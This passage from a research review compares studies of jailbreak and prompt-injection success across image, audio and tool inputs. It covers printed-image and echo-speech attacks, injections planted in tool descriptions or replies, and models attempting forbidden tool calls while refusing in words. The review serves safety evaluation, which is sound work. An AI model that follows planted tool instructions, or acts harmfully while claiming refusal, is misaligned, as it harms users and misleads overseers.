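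Weighting each path by its measured success rate would bring back the need for attack tests. The main reply to the objection is that those rates can't be trusted to last. Most of the 12 defences in the study Willison describes looked nearly perfect until someone attacked them properly. But an attacker can't use a path that doesn't exist, however good attacks become, so the count is most informative when it is zero. Cutting the number of paths from eight to six gives much less assurance, because an attacker needs only one that works.

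## Does adding images, audio or video raise jailbreak rates?

Path counts leave out jailbreaks, so only attack tests can show whether a chat model becomes easier to jailbreak when it accepts more kinds of input. Several matched comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rates rose with each added medium for most of the models tested. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference on average, with 26.0% of attacks succeeding as text alone and 24.4% with an image. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of up to 89% for image attacks on models that refused nearly all text attacks.

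Much of the disagreement between studies comes from researchers testing different things. Some add an image to a request that the text still states in full, while others put the harmful part in the image itself. The request may be plain or already an attack. Researchers also differ in whether they report the average success rate across attacks or the rate for the best attack, and in how they treat a model's failure to understand the input.

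### An image attached to an unchanged request

The simplest comparison adds a blank image to an otherwise unchanged text request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent each model 100 harmful requests with and without a blank white image. They recorded how many successes the image caused and how many it prevented, which gives the number of requests that succeeded with the image, without it, or both.

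| Model | Text alone | With blank image | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48 | 81 | 85 |

Adding the blank image stopped all 18 jailbreaks that had succeeded without it against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against Pixtral 12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, it stopped four jailbreaks but made 37 failed attempts succeed. The same image, which carries no information about the request, can therefore substantially raise or lower the jailbreak rate, depending on the model.

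The last column matters most to an attacker, who can choose whether to attach the image. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 18 requests still succeed because the attacker can leave the image out. Having the image as an option raises the number of successful requests against Pixtral 12B from 48 to 85. The five extra successes against Gemini 2.5 Flash may come from trying twice, since the image also prevented six and the model's answers vary between runs. Against Pixtral, the image added 37 successes and prevented four, which is far too lopsided to be explained by trying twice.

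Where the image lowered the jailbreak rate, it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions when they came as text alone, and 63% when they came with the blank image. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%. Both models refused only 2% of plainly neutral requests, with or without the image. If one in 100 sensitive-sounding requests were harmful, the image would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refuse about 280 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented.

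The models do not seem to be sensibly judging that pictures signal risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more of the harmless questions with a black image than with a white one. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reacted to a blank image, but its refusals rose from 14% to 40% when a system message referred to any attached file, though there was none. The hosting company's filters can't fully explain the pattern, because Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B themselves without any filter, and its refusals of harmless questions still rose by 28 to 32 points.

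In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in ten open models. When the text already states the harmful request, it mostly determines whether the model refuses. They compared refusal rates for harmful written requests with and without a harmful picture. Adding the picture changed the rate by less than four points in six of the models. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 90.7% to 76.9%, and the largest rise was in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 85.6% to 95.6%.

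The study by Ford and colleagues also mostly tests this situation, since 211 of its 363 image versions pair harmful text with a harmless picture. Its nearly equal averages are therefore weak evidence about pictures that contain the harmful content themselves.

### Moving the harmful part out of the text

Pan and colleagues took 972 harmful requests from existing test sets and converted each into 24 forms. They printed the key phrase in an image or video, illustrated it with a generated picture or clip, or had a synthetic voice read it aloud, and combined these with text. Counting text as a medium, four of the forms use one medium, eight use two and twelve use three. They tested seven open models and four of Google's Gemini models, and counted successes only among inputs that the model understood.

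| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The rate rose at both steps for nine of the 11 models. The exceptions were VITA-1.5, whose rate rose from 5.1% to 36.8% and then stayed level, and Unified-IO 2, whose rate fell from 60.3% to 57.8% before rising to 64.9%. Pan and colleagues report that all 11 models became less safe at each step, but they base this on a score that combines successes with refusals, and some of the published scores must be wrong. For example, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 0.75 for three media, but its published success and refusal rates allow at most about 0.70.

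The one-medium average is also not a text-only baseline, because it mixes text with requests made entirely in pictures, video or sound. Pan and colleagues report text separately for MiniCPM-o 2.6, where the jailbreak success rate was 15.6% for text alone, 49.8% for text with speech, 62.3% for text with a printed image, and 61.3% for all three together. Adding either speech or an image to text raised the rate substantially, but adding speech to text and an image did not raise it further. The rise from 47.3% to 60.2% in the table may therefore be due more to which forms of request went into each average than to the number of media.

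The added medium also changed where the harmful phrase appeared. The text-only form states the whole request in text, while the text in the other forms can refer to what the picture or recording contains. This could weaken refusals even if the model handled every medium equally well, because it has to combine the parts of the request before it can recognise the harm.

Experiments by Li and colleagues support this explanation. The researchers asked a fixed, neutral question about how to perform the activity in an image, so any harmful content came only from the image. InternVL3.5-8B refused 92% of harmful requests in text and 89% when the image contained printed harmful text, but only 58% when the image was a harmful picture without words. Across the ten models, refusals ranged from 62% to 100% for printed text and from 10% to 93% for pictures. Models seem to apply much of their text training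 to words they can read in an image. But an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, for instance if the model takes the picture to show something innocent, so these figures probably overstate the danger of pictures.

The researchers also searched each network for the neurons (single units of the network) that cause refusals. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points. For harmful images, they found at most nine. A model can thus process text and images in one network and still have a much more definite refusal mechanism for text, which limits the argument from a shared network.

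### Requests that are already attacks

The requests in *Omni-SafetyBench* are plain, with no persuasion or role play. Ford and colleagues instead used 363 attack scenarios from 26 experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, who wrote a text version and an image version of each scenario using the same strategy. A new medium can raise the success rate more for plain requests, which usually fail as text, than for attacks that already work as text.

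Four models received the scenarios in English and in Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, giving 52,272 ratings in all.

| Model | English, text | English, image | Spanish, text | Spanish, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
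| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Only Pixtral Large showed a large difference between text and image attacks, and its text attacks succeeded more often. Language made a bigger difference than adding an image. In English, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model, at 50.5% overall compared with 31.2% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish, Qwen Omni was more vulnerable than Pixtral Large, at 35.6% compared with 32.0%. Counting entry points would not show this reversal, because the text box and image upload are the same in both languages.

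Different people rated the two languages, so a fall from English to Spanish could mean that the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient. But general leniency would not reverse the order of two models that the same people rated. Ford and colleagues attribute the reversal to safety training that depends on language. Another possible cause is that translation weakened some of the attacks, which the red-teamers wrote in English. Role play, for example, lost much of its advantage in Spanish.

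Any rating above 1 counted as a success, so a "mildly harmful" reply had the same weight as an extremely harmful one. The result also depended more on the scenario than on the model, so another set of 363 scenarios could produce quite different averages.

Totals can also be similar even when rates within a model family have changed. The same scenarios succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-5's predecessor, 30.1% of the time as English text and 8.4% with images. For GPT-5, the text rate fell to 17.7%, but the image rate more than doubled to 18.6%. Ford and colleagues describe an overall improvement from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the 14.7% includes the Spanish results. In English alone, the rate fell only to 18.1%.

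An image can also help one style of attack and hinder another on the same model. When Zhang and colleagues added their blank image to four kinds of disguised request on Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell by a statistically significant 10 and 12 points for two of them. It rose by 10 points for another, just short of significance.

The evidence on speech is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that text attacks were generally less effective when read aloud. *JALMBench* (2025), a comparison of 12 audio models, found that speech usually succeeded more often than text, even for attacks originally written as text. Text was more successful against two of the older models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM. Whether speech raises jailbreak rates therefore seems to depend on the model. *JALMBench* attributes the high speech rates of LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 to a lack of safety training for audio.

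### The best attack and the average attack

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know how badly safety training could fail, so they looked for attacks that worked. Their 1,900 test prompts consist of 190 texts, 570 images and 1,140 recordings. The image attacks print all or part of a request in a picture, and most of the audio attacks alter a synthetic voice, for example by adding an echo.

The headline figure of 89% is the jailbreak rate for one method against Llama 4 models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, with 100 such requests per method. The same method reached at most 40.8% on more general harmful requests. The highest rates for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V on the CBRN requests were between 17% and 24%, which contradicts the paper's later statement that this method and the echo attack exceed 70% on all models.

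Llama 4 Scout's replies give a better idea of the typical result. The judge counted 305 of its 760 replies as successful attacks, or 40%. The 760 include 190 replies to text-only prompts. Even if every text-only prompt failed, the image attacks succeeded in at most 305 of 570 cases, or 54%, which is still a serious weakness but well below 89%.

Kumar and colleagues removed kinds of prompt that had little effect on the models they were testing, which biases the test set towards high jailbreak rates. This is reasonable for finding a worst case, but a fair comparison between text and images would also need the best available text attack. Each request had one text version and three image versions.

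The 0% text result and 74% audio result reported for GPT-4o also come from different models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a separate audio preview released that October. The paper gives no text baseline for any of its three audio models, so it doesn't show how much worse speech is than text. In a matched comparison on the audio preview, ordinary synthetic speech succeeded on 25% of the chemical-to-nuclear requests, and speech with an echo on 74%. This is good evidence that altering the sound can greatly increase the success rate. On general harmful requests, most of the audio attacks stayed below 10%.

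The results of *Omni-SafetyBench* also change if we count only the most successful form of attack on each model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined three media had an average success rate of 36.8%, but the most successful form used only text and noisy speech and reached 50.8%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try several forms. For four of the 11 models, the most successful form used two media, so blocking combinations of three would not have removed their weakest point.

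### When the model misunderstands

A model may fail to help an attacker because it can't make out the recording or read the picture. Pan and colleagues checked for this by asking each model, separately and harmlessly, to describe what it perceived. They then calculated

conditional success rate = harmful replies to understood inputs ÷ understood inputs

For example, a model might understand 40 of 100 recordings and give harmful answers to 20 of them. The conditional rate is then 50%, and the rate across all recordings is 20%. The conditional rate is a better guide to whether safety training covers speech. The overall rate is closer to what an attacker can achieve today, but it will rise if the developer improves only speech recognition. Ford and Kumar and their colleagues divide by all the inputs, so a model looks safer in their results when it misunderstands more of them.

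With the conditional rate, the comparison may cover different requests in each form, because a model may not understand the same ones. The requests it understands in a noisy recording, for example, may be the simpler ones.

Refusal rates have a related weakness, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which followed eight model releases, found that most models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave more standard refusals to text-only attacks than to attacks with images. Yet in the earlier English results that Ford and colleagues cite, attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.5 succeeded 7.0% of the time with images, compared with 14.3% as text. With images, it evidently gave more replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. Some of these may have been sensible safe answers and others misunderstandings, and a tester can't tell them apart without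 a check like Pan and colleagues'.

### What the safety training covered

The most direct evidence for why added media raise jailbreak rates comes from Pan and colleagues, who gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 further safety training and retested it on the same four forms. The table shows the results for one text-only training set and one that pairs images with text.

| Further safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | All three |
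|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Images with text | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Adding a printed image raised the success rate by 47 points before the model was retrained on images with text, and by only 8 points afterward. The model had the same entry points before and after. Its score on a general test of multimedia understanding fell only slightly, from 44.8% to 43.7%, so the retraining had not simply made it worse at reading pictures.

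Training on one medium also made attacks in other media less successful. Text-only training lowered the success rate of text attacks by 63%, and of attacks with images or speech by 35% to 46%. Training on images with text lowered the success rate of text attacks by as much as text-only training did, and that of speech attacks by two thirds, although it included no speech. This supports the view that different inputs share some weaknesses but not all. The two training sets differ in content and method as well as in medium. However, a second set of images with text, which used the same training method as the text-only set, gave similar results to the first, so the method is unlikely to explain the difference between text-only training and training on images with text.

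Training on examples in every medium may not be enough. Pan and colleagues converted the training examples into the same form as the test, but models trained on them did only slightly better than models trained on the originals. The improvement was smallest for inputs that combined image, speech and text.

Developers test and train for other media, but their published figures often can't be used to compare those media with text. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of +0.10% for text safety and −0.33% for image safety relative to Gemini 3.0 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists −3.1% for text and −2.3% for images relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google describes both models as safer than their predecessors, so a minus sign presumably means fewer violations. Because these figures are changes from one model to the next, they don't show whether image inputs lead to more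 violations than text inputs.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers vision in a separate section from its main tests of disallowed content. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI says it designed the safeguards to be on par with those for text and added checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt an unsafe reply. To show whether the safeguards meet that aim, a developer would have to publish jailbreak success rates for the same requests in speech and in writing.

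## Does giving a model tools raise attack success?

Giving a model tools may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests from its own user, and it exposes the model to indirect prompt injection. Researchers can measure the change in refusals by sending the same requests with and without tools. Indirect injection has no tool-free baseline, so tests of it vary the number of tools or where the attacker plants the text.

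### The same request with and without tools

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 image-reading models 7,937 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each request paired a picture with a question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models answered once without tools and once with access to four tools, for zooming in on the picture, labeling its contents, reading any text in it, and running code on it. A judge model counted an answer as a failure if it neither declined nor warned of the danger.

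| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The failure rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. All four tools work on the user's own picture, so they give no new attacker access, and a count of attack paths would stay at zero.

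The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Takehi and colleagues also counted how many requests each model refused only without tools and how many it refused only with them. If these counts cover all the requests, they imply an average rise of about 5.0 points. The counts agree with the published rates to within a point for eight of the models, but for Qwen3-VL they imply a rise of 3.7 points rather than the published 8.4.

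Tools also sometimes prevent a harmful answer. On one benchmark of 2,241 requests, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 252 requests with tools that it had refused without them, and refused 107 with tools that it had answered without them. An attacker who could try each request both with and without tools would get an answer to about 32% of them, compared with 20.8% without tools and 27.4% with them. Some of that gain would come from having two attempts.

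The researchers built the tool loop themselves, so they checked whether a commercial product behaved the same way. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests, and Google's Agentic Vision version of it failed to refuse 48.2%, a rise of 15.2 points before rounding. This suggests the effect isn't specific to the researchers' software. The comparison is looser, though, because they couldn't control Google's tools and the two versions may differ in other ways.

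Differences in the prompts don't seem to explain the main result either. On the five commercial models, tools raised failures by 4.2 points with the detailed prompts from the main test and by 3.8 points with very short ones.

In another test, the researchers gave models only the zoom tool, either the real one or a fake that returned the original picture. Models failed to refuse 34.2% of requests with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one. The researchers conclude that calling a tool matters more than what it returns. That seems right for zooming, but the other tools return text, which could have its own effect. If the zoom test covered the same 11 models, which failed to refuse an average of 32.3% of requests without tools, zooming added about two percentage points.

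Takehi and colleagues tested requests that a model had refused without tools. Failures were close to zero when the model made no tool calls and rose with each additional call. They suggest that the harmful request loses prominence as tool results accumulate after it. But the pattern is weak evidence that the calls cause the failures, because a refusal would usually end the tool calls, so the long runs will mostly be ones in which the model was already complying.

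In a better test of their explanation, they repeated the original question and picture just before the final answer. This reduced failures by 7.6%, which is about three percentage points if the figure is relative. But they also switched off the tools for that last answer, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Agent prompts, visible tools and instructions to act

A developer who adds tools usually also adds a system prompt that describes the model as an agent and tells it to use the tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues separated these two changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks with matching tools, and averaged the results over three wordings of each condition's instructions.

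The baseline was ordinary chat. Another condition added the agent prompt but no tools. In two more, the researchers made the tools visible but told the model to reply in text. One of these kept the full agent prompt, including an instruction to call tools that contradicted the request for text, and the other removed that instruction. In the last condition, the researchers told the model to carry out the task. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models and, where tools were visible, includes only the results with the full agent prompt.

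| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6.4 to 38.9 points even without any instruction to call them. When the model was told to act, refusals were 15.5 to 84.4 points below the chat rate.

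However, the researchers changed how they measured compliance when they introduced the tools. In the two conditions without tools, a judge model read the reply. In the conditions with tools, software checked whether the model had called one of the functions needed for the harmful task. This check might count a model as complying if it made one harmless-looking call and then stopped, and might miss a model that wrote out harmful advice without calling anything. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this difference, along with the different wording, could explain part of the gap. The further fall when they told models to act is firmer evidence, because the measure stayed the same. For Qwen3-32B, that fall was 43.5 points.

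The chat results poorly predicted how the models behaved with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat (94.1% and 93.5%), but when told to act, Llama refused 9.6% of the time and Gemma 78.0%.

To test whether the models had stopped recognising harm, the researchers found a pattern in the models' internal vectors that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat, then applied it to requests made with tools. The pattern ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The models therefore still held much of the information they needed to refuse, but acted on it less often. Refusal rates fell most for the third of harmful requests that the pattern scored as least harmful, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

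Refusals were also easier to overcome when the model had tools. The researchers took requests that each model refused both with tools and in chat, then ran an automated search of up to 40 steps in each setting for text that would break the refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the search succeeded for 92% of requests with tools and 25% in chat. On Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 100% and 0%, but on Ministral-3-8B they were 100% and 92%. Many of the percentages fit a sample of about 12 requests per model, so the exact rates are unreliable. The search also aimed for a different output in each setting, and a tool call may be easier to trigger than a harmful written answer.

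### Does refusing in chat predict safe tool calls?

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested each one in chat, with tools, and with tools plus added pressure to comply. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke any of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval.

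The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates. It shows the share of all requests that the model either failed to refuse in chat or answered with an unsafe call when it had tools.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 69% |
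| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 45% |

Three of the five models made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, so tools did not always raise the overall failure rate. But with tools, every model failed on some requests it had refused in chat. An attacker who could use both versions of the product would therefore succeed on more requests than one who had only the chat version.

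Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls on 52% of the requests it had refused, compared with 23% for Llama. Command R's rate was low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions didn't. Pressure in the wording didn't consistently raise the rate among refused requests, which rose from 52% to 66% for Qwen, stayed the same for Llama, and fell slightly for Gemma. The system prompt often had a larger effect. Including a safety reminder in it reduced Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

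Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared models' written responses with their actions in the same run. They tested six commercial and open models in 17,420 runs, of which 13,533 used jailbreak scenarios and the rest used legitimate requests. The models had tools in every run, so the study can't measure how much adding tools changes their behaviour, but it can show whether a model that refuses in writing also avoids harmful actions.

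Models sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call even in runs where their final reply was a refusal. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The corresponding figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

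Some of these runs are less contradictory than they sound. The researchers scored only the final reply, so a model could open records, see that they were confidential and decline to pass them on. In most domains, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden. Opening records without permission is still a failure, but a less serious one than sending them to an attacker.

As with Command R, a model can look safe because it avoids tools. Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of jailbreak runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it called no tools at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

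Results also differed by the kind of tool. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 98% of runs with personnel tools and 49% of runs with tools for managing computer systems. Averaged over the six models, the figures were 56% and 21%. Since each domain had its own scenarios and rules, the difference can't be attributed to the tools alone.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried having the surrounding software block forbidden tool calls. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted these calls, although the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. It did reduce the share of runs in which private data appeared in the reply, by between 6 and 31 points depending on the model.

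### More tools can help or hinder an injection

Tests that vary the number of tools have produced opposite results. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports attacks on agents connected to between one and five tool servers, of which the attacker controlled one. The success rate rose with every increase in the number of servers:

| Servers connected | Servers under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
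| 1 | 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 78.3% |

The attack succeeded more often each time, even though the attacker controlled a smaller share of the servers. With five servers, it also interfered with other servers in 72.4% of cases. This fits the argument that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can reach. But if interference with any server counts as a success, some of the rise may come from giving the attacker more targets, much as extra attempts raise a jailbreak rate. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's approval lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

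Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SEAL* that extra tools could also hinder an attacker. Their attack tries to make an agent choose a malicious tool from those available. They tuned it for an agent with three tools, then tried it on agents with more. They also tuned versions for larger sets of tools. The test covered one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and one task, with the attack placed at six different points in the task.

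| Tools available | Successes, tuned for 3 tools | Successes, tuned for larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Most of the apparent protection from adding tools disappeared once the attacker prepared for the larger set. A tester who had tried only the original attack would have wrongly concluded that having 20 tools made the agent safe. With only six trials per condition, the remaining drop from six successes to four could easily be chance.

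The two results are compatible because the extra tools play different roles. They give a hijacked agent more to misuse in *Breaking the Protocol*, whereas in *SEAL* they compete with the malicious tool for the agent's attention. Neither study supports a fixed increase in risk per tool, and the number of visible risky tools also poorly predicted how many attacks succeeded in Iyer and Babu's simulation.

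### Where the planted text appears

An injection can succeed only if the agent reads the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much this matters by planting instructions in the result of one of the first five tool calls. Each position was tested on 20 office tasks, such as scheduling and managing files. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, including the success rate among runs that reached the planted text, which is calculated from the published counts.

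| Position of the planted text | Never reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Attack success dropped between the first and second positions mostly because the agent finished its task before it reached the text. Among runs that did reach it, the attack worked almost as often. The later drop may show growing resistance, but it rests on seven runs at the third position and five at the fourth and fifth combined. Each task needed only three calls, so the agent would normally finish before the last two positions. An agent that routinely makes dozens of calls would reach text that this one did not.

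Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks entered there. This would add little overhead, but an attacker who knew about it could target a later call. In the four file-theft tasks, the attack already succeeded more often at the second position (three times) than at the first (twice).

Other choices had effects of a similar size. When only the style of the planted instruction changed, the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini at the first position ranged from 25% to 75%, but with 20 runs per style the differences were not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted instructions at any position, partly because it called fewer tools and partly because it ignored the instructions it encountered.

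An attack can still succeed late in a task. In a task with 20 rounds, Zhou and colleagues found that a simple attack soon stopped working as the task went on, even on larger models, but their tuned attack held up much better. In five shorter tasks on Qwen-2.5-7B, the tuned attack succeeded in 65% to 80% of runs at the point in each task where it was least effective.

Planted text can also enter through different parts of a tool. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 attack cases on ten models, using tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The attacks put instructions in a tool's description, its reply or documents it retrieved. Some replies were disguised as messages from the user, and others reported a false error. In another attack, the tool requested information it didn't need from the agent.

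| Model | Description | Reply posing as the user | Reply with a false error | Retrieved document | Request for unneeded information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 76.5% |

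The places where malicious instructions work best differ between models. GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in a malicious tool's reply but often obeyed those in its description, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. An analyst who used the same effort values for tool replies and descriptions across both models would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

Requests for unneeded information worked most often, but they may also do the least harm. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the tool requests the name of the language model. The rates for retrieved documents are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model. The study also compares attacks with and without harmless tools present, but it used different kinds of attack in each group, so the comparison does not show the effect of having more tools.

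### Coding, computer use and other tools

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) covers attacks on agents that call ordinary tools, write code, or operate a computer. It gives fuller results for what appears to be the public competition that CAISI described. Of more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

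These rates are lower than most of those in the smaller studies, partly because the agent had to both carry out the harmful action and conceal it for an attack to succeed. On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. The rates count individual attempts, so they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The range of 0.5% to 8.5% describes differences between models, not kinds of tool. Even separate rates for coding and computer use would be hard to compare, because the harmful actions and the places to hide instructions differ. A matched test would require planting the same instruction, such as one to send a particular file to an outsider, in a code repository, a web page and an email, and allowing the same number of attempts for each.

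Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to hijack because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Their results are mixed. GPT-5 completed more of its legitimate tasks under attack than GPT-4o mini did (84% versus 72%), yet fewer attacks succeeded against it (37% versus 59%). In the competition, a model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general ability.

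Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks found on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A developer who tests a new email or coding tool only with attacks found on a weaker model is therefore likely to underestimate the risk.

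## Do attack-surface measures predict attack success?

If an attack-surface score predicted how often attacks succeed, developers could skip a lot of testing. No published study seems to have correlated such a score with measured attack success across AI systems, and nobody seems to have tested Manadhata and Wing's totals for ordinary software that way either. Published attack results allow some rough checks, and these suggest that plain counts predict attack success poorly.

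### What would count as a prediction

The analyst has to fix the score, including its weights, before anyone attacks the systems. If the analyst lowers the effort value for images after seeing that image attacks work well, the score already reflects the results it is supposed to predict. The score also has to predict attack success on systems that weren't used to set its weights. Howard's score for Windows agreed with the record of past worms partly because he had chosen its attack vectors from past attacks.

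The score should also beat forecasts that cost almost nothing. One is the model's name, meaning how often attacks on that model have succeeded before. Another is its text-only rate. For a new model with no record, the simplest forecast is the average of other models. A common way to express the comparison is

skill = 1 − (average error of the score ÷ average error of the simple forecast)

A score that predicts perfectly has a skill of 1, and one that predicts no better than the simple forecast has a skill of 0. If the simple forecast is off by 10 percentage points on average and the score's prediction is off by 8, the skill is 0.2.

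Iyer and Babu's simulation is the closest anyone has come to such a test. Across their five ways of choosing which tools to show, the number of visible risky tools correctly predicted the order of the attack success rates, apart from a tie at the top, but predicted their size poorly. They also designed the count, the tasks and the attacks together, so this result falls well short of a prediction about real systems.

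### Models with the same entry points

The 11 models that Pan and colleagues tested all accept text, images, audio and video, so they all score the same on a count of modalities. Yet the attack success rate for requests that combine three media ranged from 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 64.9% for Unified-IO 2.

The best forecast from the count alone is the average rate of the other models. The table compares that forecast with two that use other results for the same model. The errors are calculated from the published rates by leaving out each model in turn and using the other ten to help forecast its three-media rate.

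| What the forecaster knows about the model | Forecast | Average error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which modalities it accepts | Average of the other ten | 12.2 points | 0 |
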